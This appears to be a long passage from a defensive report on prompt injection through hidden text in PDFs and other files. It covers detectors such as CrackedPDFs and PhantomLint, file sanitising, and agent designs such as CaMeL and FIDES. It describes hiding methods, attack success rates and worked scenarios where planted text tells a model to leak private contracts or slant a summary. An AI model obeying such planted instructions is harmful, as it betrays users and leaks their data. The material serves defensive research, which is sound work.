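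The benchmark also tests for harmful actions that cannot be undone, such as deleting data, sending it out or making a payment. Giving a supplier undeserved praise is not one of these, so a model could score well and still write slanted summaries. A company that mainly wants unbiased summaries needs a separate test that compares summaries of documents containing planted instructions with summaries of clean copies.

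### Whether the problem can be solved

Some observers see the recent results as a sign that training is making models more resistant to planted instructions. The Decoder suggested in July that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in the browser, after no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with auto mode on. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post that Willison (2026) quoted. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and David C had given the same warning for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

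Cherny and David C disagree less than they seem to, because they are applying different standards. Cherny was describing how rarely known attacks work, while David C was asking for a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker writes. A falling attack success rate is good evidence of progress against known attacks, but it cannot establish that guarantee, since no test covers every possible wording.

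Opus 5's results depended heavily on the attacker. In the same 40 coding scenarios, the share of successful attempts rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when Gray Swan replaced one version of Shade with a better-trained one, though Anthropic had not weakened the model. The first figure alone would have been a very poor guide to the model's resistance to the second attacker. Researchers have also found that attackers can adapt to and beat many published defences, including some with reported attack success rates of zero.

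Anthropic replies that the stronger test is highly permissive. Shade trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker, by contrast, doesn't know how a company has set up its assistant and risks discovery with every failure. This is a fair objection to treating 90.93% as a forecast, but it is weaker for widely sold assistants, because an attacker can practise on a private account without alerting the victim.

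For every model, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the competition also gives no sign that attackers run out of ideas. If the models had only a few weaknesses, successes should have become rarer as participants ran out of new ones to exploit. However, participants could make small changes to a successful wording and reuse it, so the steady rise doesn't prove that they kept finding new weaknesses.

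Better training should still stop most crude attacks in documents sent to large numbers of people, and it makes a working attack slower and more expensive to develop. It is less effective against a patient attacker with one valuable target, so Dziemian and colleagues recommend adding defences in the system around the model, including designs that prevent untrusted text from controlling what an agent does.

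## Finding hidden text before the model reads it: the CrackedPDFs benchmark

A company can also screen documents for hidden instructions before they reach the model. One way is to extract the text from a PDF and run a classifier on it, but by then the ingestion pipeline has usually reduced the file to plain text, which removes the evidence that a person could not see some of the words.

Without that evidence, a text filter can raise false alarms about documents that discuss prompt injection openly. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) gives itself as an example, since it prints many planted instructions but hides none. A text filter can also miss hidden text that sounds ordinary, such as the hidden keywords in the CV study described earlier, which read just like the visible parts of a CV. That study, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues,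 2026), ran Meta's classifier PromptGuard on the extracted text of 10,000 CVs. PromptGuard caught five of the 100 that contained hidden injections.

### What CrackedPDFs tests

Thienpreecha and Subramanian released *CrackedPDFs* in July 2026 to test whether a detector does better if it examines a PDF before it is flattened. The benchmark has 29,322 one-page PDFs, which a program generated from 4,983 base documents such as invoices, memos, forms and course handouts. Hidden instructions appear in 9,774 of the PDFs. The rest are harmless and include lookalikes, which are variants of the same base documents. Without lookalikes, a detector could score well just by recognising that a program had altered the file. The researchers also put all versions of a base document in the same set, either training or test, so a detector could not succeed by remembering documents.

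The main CrackedPDFs detector combines the extracted text with features of the PDF's structure, such as how much text is white, tiny or off the page. In a test on 2,919 files, it flagged 971 of the 973 that contained hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files.

Precision is the share of flagged files that really contain a hidden instruction, here 971 out of 1,049, or 92.6%. Recall is the share of files with hidden instructions that the detector flags, here 971 out of 973, or 99.8%. The F1 score combines the two:

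F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The combined detector's F1 was 0.960. The table compares it with the other detectors in the same test.

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, on extracted text | 0.390 |
| Logistic regression, on PDF structure | 0.502 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| XGBoost, on PDF structure | 0.651 |
| Combined detector, on structure and text | 0.960 |
| Word-frequency model, on extracted text | 1.000 |

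A third of the test files contained an instruction, so flagging every file would have scored 0.5. PromptGuard scored lower, with a recall of 25.2%, and logistic regression did barely better.

### A perfect score from the wrong clues

The word-frequency model got every file right using only extracted text, but when Thienpreecha and Subramanian checked which words it relied on, they found fixed markers and other artificial phrases left by their own generator. The program had wrapped each planted instruction in a marker so that the researchers could confirm it was there. A real attacker would not include these markers or phrases. The researchers therefore don't count the perfect score as evidence against examining the PDF itself, and they had removed the known markers from the text they gave the combined detector.

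Retraining the detectors on randomly shuffled labels lowered the combined detector's F1 to 0.500. This rules out luck as the explanation for its original score, but the detector could still have relied on a shortcut such as a leftover marker, which would also stop being useful once the labels were random.

Some doubt remains about the combined detector. Structure alone scored at most 0.651, so much of the improvement came from also examining the text, and the same generator produced the planted text for both training and testing. The benchmark supports examining structure and text together, but does not show that structure alone is enough.

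The detector also did poorly on some hiding methods that the researchers had left out of its training. For acrostics, which spell out a message in selected letters of other text, it scored the file with the hidden message above its harmless lookalike in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. For microglyph steganography, it ranked every pair correctly, but its F1 was low because the cut-off it used to flag files didn't suit the scores. A company facing a new hiding method would not know in advance how to adjust that cut-off.

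Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim that the results apply to real documents. All their files are synthetic and one page long, none are scans, and no attacker revised the hidden text to evade the detector.

### False alarms when hidden instructions are rare

The detector's precision of 92.6% also depends on how common hidden instructions were in the test. If a company received a million PDFs and one in 10,000 contained a hidden instruction, the detector would catch nearly all of those 100 files. But in the test it wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4.0%. At that rate, it would raise about 40,000 false alarms on the other 999,900 files. About one alarm in 400 would be real, and an employee who spent two minutes on each alarm would need more than 1,300 hours to check them all.

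The figure of 40,000 assumes that the company's files resemble the test files, where half of the harmless files were lookalikes. The published results imply that the detector flagged about 8% of the lookalikes and almost none of the unaltered originals. It was right on 95.9% of the 973 files with instructions and their 973 lookalikes, which means about 80 errors, only two of which were misses. A company whose ordinary files contain little unusual text might get far fewer than 40,000 false alarms, but the benchmark can't predict the number for a company with many scanned contracts.

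Hidden text is much more common in CVs. Zhang and colleagues found injections in about 1% of them. ManpowerGroup, a large American staffing firm, detects hidden text in roughly 10% of the CVs it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). The two figures may differ because Zhang and colleagues tried to exclude accidental hidden text. One in five of the combined detector's alarms would be real at a rate of 1%, and nearly three in four at a rate of 10%.

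### Comparing the text layer with the page

A detector can also check directly whether the words in the text layer appear on the page. Murray's PhantomLint, a free tool released in August 2025, does this in four steps:

1. It searches each block of text for passages similar in meaning to ten phrases typical of planted instructions.
2. It makes an image of the smallest part of the page that contains a suspicious block, and runs character recognition on it.
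3. It lists the words that are in the text layer but that the recognition software did not find in the image.
4. It reports the passage if the missing words overlap with the suspicious ones.

PhantomLint works regardless of how someone hid the text, because white type, tiny type and text beneath a picture all leave words in the text layer that are missing from the image of the page. It caught the hidden instruction in all 26 files that Murray made to test different hiding methods, and in all 113 real documents with hidden instructions, most of them CVs and preprints. It did not flag six documents with visible instructions.

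Murray also ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted for ICML 2025. It flagged three (0.092%), all of them false alarms caused by character recognition errors, for example on very small print. Murray chose these papers because ICML's organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers. The papers' authors may have removed the instructions before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

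PhantomLint's perfect result on real documents does not show how well it handles unfamiliar wording. Murray found most of the documents by searching Google for well-known phrases from planted instructions, and PhantomLint's list contains several of the same phrases. The PDF that deceived Notion's agent, for example, read like an internal work instruction and might have got past the tool's first step.

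Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for CVs that do not depend on a list of phrases. One uses rules to find text that is tiny, close to the background colour or almost without visible ink, then has a language model judge whether someone hid it deliberately. The other gives a model the page images and extracted text and has it look for differences between them. The researchers compared the two on 62,029 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ, which now uses both detectors, and checked a sample by hand.

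| Flagged by | CVs | Checked by hand | Injections confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The rules falsely flagged decorative text and fragments of watermarks. The image comparison sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden. It also timed out on some unusually long CVs, which the researchers excluded.

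A check of 100 unflagged CVs found no injections, but the true rate among unflagged CVs could still be as high as about 3%. That would be 1,800 CVs, more than twice as many as the two detectors found together.

The rules cost about $100 per million CVs and took 1.35 seconds per CV, while the image comparison cost about $13,400 per million and took 25 seconds per CV. PhantomLint took 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop.

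The next table applies the base-rate calculation to all four detectors. For the two CV detectors, it counts only injections that at least one of them found, so it may overstate how many they catch.

| Detector | Harmless files flagged | False alarms per million files, if 1 in 10,000 is bad | Alarms that are real, if 1 in 10,000 is bad | Alarms that are real, if 1 in 100 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
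| CrackedPDFs combined detector | 4.0% | 40,000 | 0.25% | 20% |
| CV rules and language model | 0.18% | 1,800 | 5% | 84% |
| PhantomLint | 0.09% | 920 | 10% | 92% |
| CV image comparison | 0.07% | 720 | 10% | 92% |

These figures can't be used to rank the detectors, because each was tested on different files and CrackedPDFs deliberately included difficult ones. But if only one file in 10,000 contains hidden instructions, even the lowest false-alarm rate would produce nine false alarms for every correct one.

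### Giving the model only what the page shows

A company can process every file in a way that removes hidden text, instead of trying to identify bad files. For example, it can run text recognition on images of the pages and give the model only the result. This worked against white and tiny type in Keuper's test of PDF readers. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, tested it more widely, against 25 ways a PDF's extracted text can differ from its page. They call it the strongest defence against such files, provided the service applies it consistently.

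With PDFs of up to 80 pages, none of the 25 methods got content that was invisible on the page into the answers of Google's Gemini 3 web chat. With a 120-page PDF, 21 of them did, and the user got no notice that the processing had changed. Liu and Ming suspect that Google switches to text extraction for long files to save money.

Supplying page images alongside the extracted text does not reliably stop hidden text from misleading a model. Anthropic and OpenAI document that arrangement for their developer services, yet 15 of the 25 methods worked at least once on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21 on GPT-5.4. The models often repeated the extracted text even though the page image contradicted it. A smaller and a larger Claude model were vulnerable to the same 15 methods, so a company can't count on a more capable model to notice the difference. The tests planted false facts rather than instructions,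 so they measure whether a model repeats hidden text, not whether it would obey hidden instructions.

Images take more tokens to process. For one Amazon service that offers Claude, Anthropic estimates that a three-page PDF takes about 1,000 tokens as text and 7,000 as text with images. Character recognition can also misread a price, and it loses the written descriptions of charts that some PDFs contain for blind readers. It can also pick up text that a person cannot see. Murray had to blur faint parts of the page because the software could read off-white text on a white background.

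Claude, like Gemini, receives only the text of Word files, according to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, so a company would first have to convert those files to PDF.

### Cleaning or rebuilding the file

Removing metadata, comments and invisible text takes fewer resources and leaves the visible words unchanged, but the filter has to recognise each hiding method. Liu and Ming tested OpenDataLoader, a PDF extractor marketed as protecting against hidden instructions. It removed near-invisible tiny text and hidden layers but let through several other kinds of hidden text. Filtering also doesn't help when a file has no hidden text, such as one whose visible words are extracted in a different order from the one on the page.

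*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested a combination of filters on 104 synthetic CVs. The filters removed hidden elements, comments, metadata, unusual characters and phrases typical of attacks, but 16.7% of the attacks still worked. This is only a rough illustration, because the test used a simple program instead of a language model, and the CVs were web-style files rather than PDFs.

Cleaning can also damage legitimate documents. A lawyer who wants a summary of a negotiation may need the comments on the contract. Replacement text in a PDF often exists for screen readers, search or copying, so deleting it makes the file less accessible. A scanned contract's only text layer may be invisible, so a filter that removes all invisible text would leave the model with nothing to read.

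Rebuilding the file avoids that last problem. The software turns every page into an image, recognises the text again and saves both as a new PDF. Any hidden comments, metadata or layers disappear, and the new text layer comes from the visible page. This would also help with scans whose text layer is wrong. A test suite by the software project multivon-ai includes ten invoices whose invisible text gives a different amount from the one on the page. GPT-5.4 passed eight of the ten tests.

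A rebuilt PDF loses its links, form fields and accessibility structure, and any digital signature no longer applies. A company can limit the damage by giving the rebuilt copy only to the model and keeping the original for people. Rebuilding also has the drawbacks of character recognition, including the time it takes. Liu and Ming measured more than 20 seconds per academic paper for making the images and recognising the text, compared with less than 0.3 seconds for their scanner for suspicious PDF structures.

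### Quarantine and warnings

A company can instead hold flagged files until someone has checked them. This preserves the document but delays it, and every false alarm takes staff time. For example, Liu and Ming's fast scanner gave high-confidence warnings about the fonts in 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers. The researchers inspected 30 of these papers and found nothing malicious. Most of the warnings came from a harmless quirk of LaTeX, a typesetting program. Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to choose files for a closer comparison, not to block them.

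Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms. All 100 sampled CVs that both of Zhang and colleagues' detectors flagged contained real injections. But the researchers estimate that a company that held back only the CVs flagged by both would miss about 29% of the injections that at least one detector found. The company could hold back files that both detectors flag and show a warning for files that only one flags.

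Even a correct alarm does not prove that the sender intended to cheat. Kingery (2026) reports in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* that some applicants may have unknowingly used templates that contained hidden text. Automatically rejecting flagged CVs would punish those applicants.

Another option is to show the user the hidden passage before the assistant answers. PhantomLint and both CV detectors identify the suspicious words, so the user doesn't have to search the whole file. Someone who sees that a supplier's proposal contains invisible praise for the supplier can judge it at once. The warning should show only hidden text that differs from the visible page, because otherwise every searchable scan would trigger it. The warning offers little protection when an agent works unattended.

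### Instructions in plain sight

None of these methods can reliably stop an instruction printed in ordinary type. The text layer matches the page, character recognition copies the instruction, and a rebuilt file still contains it. In Barach's test, every planted instruction that escaped detection was visible.

Barach argues that this forces attackers to choose between staying invisible and getting past the filters. The argument works well for a one-page CV that a recruiter may open. It is weaker for a 150-page proposal, because the purchasing manager wants a summary to avoid reading all of it and may never see a visible instruction on page 112. A text classifier could still flag the instruction, but only from its wording.

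## Limiting what a deceived summariser can do: CaMeL and related designs

If a hidden instruction gets past every filter and the model follows it, the harm depends on what the assistant can do. Several research groups have therefore designed agents assuming that planted text will sometimes deceive the model. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published one such design, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), in 2025.

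### How CaMeL separates the plan from the document

CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models. A planning model uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the system handles a request:

1. The planning model receives the user's request, but not the document. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
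2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores whatever they return in named variables, which the planning model can refer to without seeing their contents.
3. When the program needs something from a document, such as a client's name or a summary, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and the labels follow the data through the program.
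5. Before each tool call, a policy (a short piece of ordinary code) examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

The quarantined model can still follow an instruction in the document, but it can only return a wrong value, because the program that decides which tools to use already exists before the model reads the document. Parameterised queries protect a database in a similar way, with the user's request corresponding to the command and the document to the input.

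A fixed plan does not protect the data that passes through it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send notes to the client named in a document. The plan includes an email, but text planted in the document could supply an attacker's address. A policy can block that email by requiring the address to come from the user or the company's records.

The program may also contain branches, for example one for proposals within the budget and one for proposals above it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that untrusted text can influence which branch runs but cannot add a new one.

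### Results and costs

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging app Slack. It has 97 user tasks, and its attacks put instructions into what the agent's tools return. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) uses AgentDojo to compare CaMeL with an undefended agent and with the paper's own simpler defence, a "sanitizer". The sanitizer uses a language model to remove suspicious content from everything a tool returns. The table gives results for GPT-4o.

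| | No defence | Sanitizer | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.0% | 74.1% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed, under attack | 50.0% | 69.2% | 54.5% |
| Attack success rate | 57.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but without an attacker present it completed only 53.6% of tasks (give or take about ten points), 29 percentage points fewer than the undefended agent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the CaMeL developers' own figures because they could not completely reproduce them. The developers also reported that the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with an ordinary agent.

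The sanitizer looks better on these figures, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak, and a defence that removes suspicious text depends on recognising it. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences with planted text that a program revised after each failure. They did not test that sanitizer, but they did test DataFilter, which also removes instructions from what the agent reads. On GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate against DataFilter rose from 12.6% with fixed attacks to 33.4% with revised ones. Against PIGuard, a classifier that had blocked every fixed attack, it rose to 28.0%.

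CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall. Ma and colleagues explain that it tracks where data came from, so rewording an instruction does not help an attacker as long as the policies are correct. CaMeL also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on more recent models in October 2026, using a version of AgentDojo in which one agent passes parts of each task to several others. They switched off CaMeL's policies, so the test measured only the effect of separating the plan from untrusted text. Each figure in the table is the attack success rate in 949 tests.

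| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |

CaMeL reduced the average from 12.9% to 0.2%, but most of that improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks rather than immunity, and the gap between fixed and revised attacks in AutoDojo supports their warning. The argument for using CaMeL with a strong model is that its protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

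The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all passed from one agent to another. One agent put text from an untrusted source into its message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. Giving every agent its own CaMeL therefore did not protect the system as a whole. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents send each other instructions and data separately, and no attack then succeeded.

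CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. On a different benchmark, of industrial maintenance work, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Sending instructions and data separately lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, CaMeL cannot add a step to its program when it finds an unexpected result.

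Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) analyse CaMeL's labels mathematically in *The LLMbda Calculus* and find that the labels also let small amounts of information escape. For example, a program might change a variable only if a confidential file contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the variable keeps its old value and label, even though the unchanged value reveals that the word is absent. Each such leak reveals only a yes or no, but a program that runs many such tests could reveal more.

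### FIDES: letting the planner see some results

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft researchers. Its planning model works one step at a time and sees trusted results directly, while the software hides untrusted ones in variables. The model can therefore adjust its plan more easily than CaMeL's can.

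Each piece of data has two labels. One records whether it is trusted and the other records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and the people who may read it are those who could read both:

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. FIDES then applies two main rules. It allows an action with serious consequences only if no untrusted text influenced the choice of action, and it allows data to be sent only if every recipient may read it.

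Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on what an untrusted document contains, for example whether an email includes a meeting request. The planning model can send the question to a quarantined model that returns only yes or no, which is too short to carry a planted instruction. It can also read the text stored in the variable, but everything it does afterwards counts as influenced by untrusted text, so the rules block most consequential actions.

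Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the yes-or-no feature. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without the rules. With the rules, no attacks succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules | FIDES, rules |
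|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The rules alone were enough to stop the attacks, and hiding untrusted text in variables mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under those rules. Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without the rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50%. FIDES did worse on travel because the rules allowed most travel tools anyway and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

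The count of zero successful attacks leaves out some attacks that matter for summaries. Costa and colleagues checked by hand the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful and excluded some, including attacks that changed the wording of a text without changing the agent's actions or revealing private data. A slanted summary would fall into that group.

Developers can now use FIDES in their own products. Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also built prototypes that apply the same kind of labels in GitHub Copilot CLI, its programming assistant. But Microsoft 365 Copilot remained vulnerable to the ReLeak attacks until November.

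### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

A company that builds a summariser may not need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, and that developers should build agents for narrower jobs. They give six ways to apply the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

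| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own file wrong |
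| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only through variables | Change what a variable contains |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a whole program first, as in CaMeL | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's message after turning it into a query | Affect the query, but not the later answer |

Map-reduce suits a company that receives many documents. For example, if an assistant has to find this month's invoices and send them to accounts, a separate model can read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. Hidden instructions in a malicious file can cause that file to be included in the batch, but they cannot affect how the assistant treats the other files.

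Context minimisation deals with text that arrives in the user's message, which CaMeL and FIDES treat as trusted. If a purchasing manager pastes a proposal into the chat box instead of attaching it, the planning model reads the supplier's text directly, and the separation no longer protects the company. An application could avoid this by providing a separate box for pasted documents and labelling its contents as untrusted.

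Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a manager could apply without reading any code. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, usually with a person approving its actions. The rule adapts Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property also covers changes inside the company. The rule would therefore apply to an agent that forwards a fraudulent invoice to a colleague.

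The Rule of Two is easy to apply but less precise than labels. It treats all of an agent's private data alike, while FIDES can let one file go to a supplier and block another. Meta acknowledges that an agent that follows the rule can still give the user misinformation, and that users may confirm a warning without reading it.

### A supplier's PDF beside private contracts

Suppose the purchasing manager attaches a supplier's proposal and asks the assistant to summarise it and save the summary in the folder that holds the company's private contracts. The PDF contains planted instructions for the model to send the contracts to an outside server and to falsely describe the supplier as the cheapest.

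An ordinary agent would read the PDF with access to the folder and perhaps to the web, so whether the contracts leaked would depend on whether the model obeyed the hidden instructions. The table shows how a system like CaMeL would handle the same request.

| Step | What happens | What the planted text can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The planning model writes a program that opens the PDF, summarises it and saves the summary | Nothing, because this model has not seen the PDF |
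| Read | The interpreter extracts the text and labels it as the supplier's | Nothing yet |
| Summarise | The quarantined model writes the summary | The whole content of the summary |
| Check | The policy confirms that the user chose the folder and that its readers may see the summary | Nothing, because the policy does not rely on the wording |
| Save | The interpreter saves the summary with its label | What colleagues later read |

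The planning step prevents the theft because the program contains no instruction to open a contract or connect to a server, and the quarantined model cannot add one. That model also never receives the contracts, so it cannot include their contents in its summary.

Suppose the manager instead asks the assistant to compare the proposal with the existing contracts and email the supplier some questions. The plan must include both reading the contracts and emailing an outsider, so the planning step no longer protects the contracts. Planted text could make the quarantined model copy rival suppliers' prices into the questions. The policy check would have to stop this. Because the supplier may not read the contracts, it may not read anything made from them, so the software would block the email or hold it for approval.

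In both cases the false claim about price gets through. The user asked for a summary and the assistant saved one in the right place, so no action breaks a rule. Costa and colleagues give a similar example of this limit, in which a planted instruction could make a summary of emails come out empty. They note that a stricter policy could also require the content of a message to be trusted. But everything in a supplier's proposal is untrusted, so that policy would prevent the assistant from saving any summary of it.

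The manager can catch the false claim only by comparing the summary with the proposal or with other bids. The assistant could make this easier by giving a page number for each claim, though that page may contain the planted text. A summary can also contain an instruction to its human reader. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe a PDF whose hidden text reappears in the summary as a direction to forward a file, which the user might then do by hand. They recommend scanning the assistant's answers for such directions, but the scan, like file screening, has to recognise the wording.

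If the folder does not keep the saved summary's label, another assistant may find the summary months later and treat it as the company's own text. It would then trust any planted wording that survived in the summary more than it would have in the PDF, much as in the attacks that passed from one agent to another.

### Lost usefulness, tired approvers and too many rules

An agent that completes half its tasks is arguably of little use. The loss of usefulness is greatest when a document has to determine what the agent does, as when a user asks it to do everything on a to-do list. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed were of this kind, which it blocks by design.

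Those requests are also the most dangerous. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o mini without a defence, attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let a document determine the agent's actions, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two groups of more precise requests. Summarising does not usually require the agent to take its actions from a document, because the steps are known before it opens the file. Costa and colleagues found that for 95% of AgentDojo's office tasks, the right sequence of actions did not depend on the documents' contents. A company could therefore use a restricted agent for summaries and keep a less restricted one for documents written by its own staff.

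Another objection is that these systems hand the difficult decisions to people. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and the users of Claude Code who approved 93% of requests suggest that they are right. Microsoft replies that labels reduce the need for human intervention, since software can allow an action when it knows that the data is trusted and the recipient may see it. Tallam and Miller suggest dividing actions by risk:

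- the assistant reads non-confidential data without asking;
- it asks for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files;
- it gets stronger approval before sending anything out or doing something irreversible.

This should leave fewer requests to read, but Tallam and Miller did not test it with CaMeL.

Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them correct. Tallam and Miller, of the company SentinelAI, warn that a large organisation with hundreds of tools could end up with hundreds of inconsistent rules. A wrong rule can remove the protection without anyone noticing. General rules can keep the number down, and FIDES used only three for all of AgentDojo. A summariser that can only open a file and save text needs even fewer.

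Software can also check a plan against the rules before the plan runs. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, turns the planning model's program into a map of possible paths and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as a path that takes a serious action without approval. If it finds one, the planning model gets a description of the problem and tries again. This avoids running a plan that would fail near the end. But the map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans, and it does not test whether the company chose the right rules.

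### A hardened pipeline

A company can get much of this protection without installing CaMeL by limiting an ordinary summariser in the following order. The early steps remove abilities that an attacker could misuse through planted text, so less depends on the human checks and logs at the end. Screening files before any of these steps can reduce the number of attacks that reach the model.

1. Give the assistant the least access that the job needs. To file a summary beside the contracts, it needs permission to save a new file in the folder but not to read the others. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take there.

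2. Open each untrusted file in a separate session, with no mailbox, stored memory or other documents. Meta's rule applies to each session, so a fresh one can safely have abilities that would be dangerous in combination. Only the finished summary should leave the session, and the next assistant to read it should still treat it as the supplier's text.

3. Do not load links or images automatically. FIDES treats an answer to the user as harmless by default and checks only tool calls, but EchoLeak sent data out through an image in an answer. The application should therefore show the summary as plain text, both in the chat and wherever it is saved.

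4. Restrict the remaining outward channels. A summariser can usually do without network access, and any address a company does allow must not accept data on an outsider's behalf. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode is a ready-made version of this step. OpenAI explains that browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves its own network. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that the mode also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, and that it cannot stop the injections themselves. OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most users, but it suits someone who summarises strangers' files in an account connected to private data.

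5. Require approval before the first action that the user cannot undo, unlike Notion's prompt, which appeared after the data had gone. The request should show the exact text, its destination and the documents it came from. If the manager sees that an email to a supplier draws on a rival's contract, the mistake is obvious even if the wording looks normal.

6. Keep logs that connect each action to the user's request and the files the assistant had read. A list of tool calls alone may show only permitted activity, whereas a log that includes the request can reveal that someone who wanted a summary got a file upload as well. If the company later finds that a PDF was malicious, the same log shows which summaries to withdraw.
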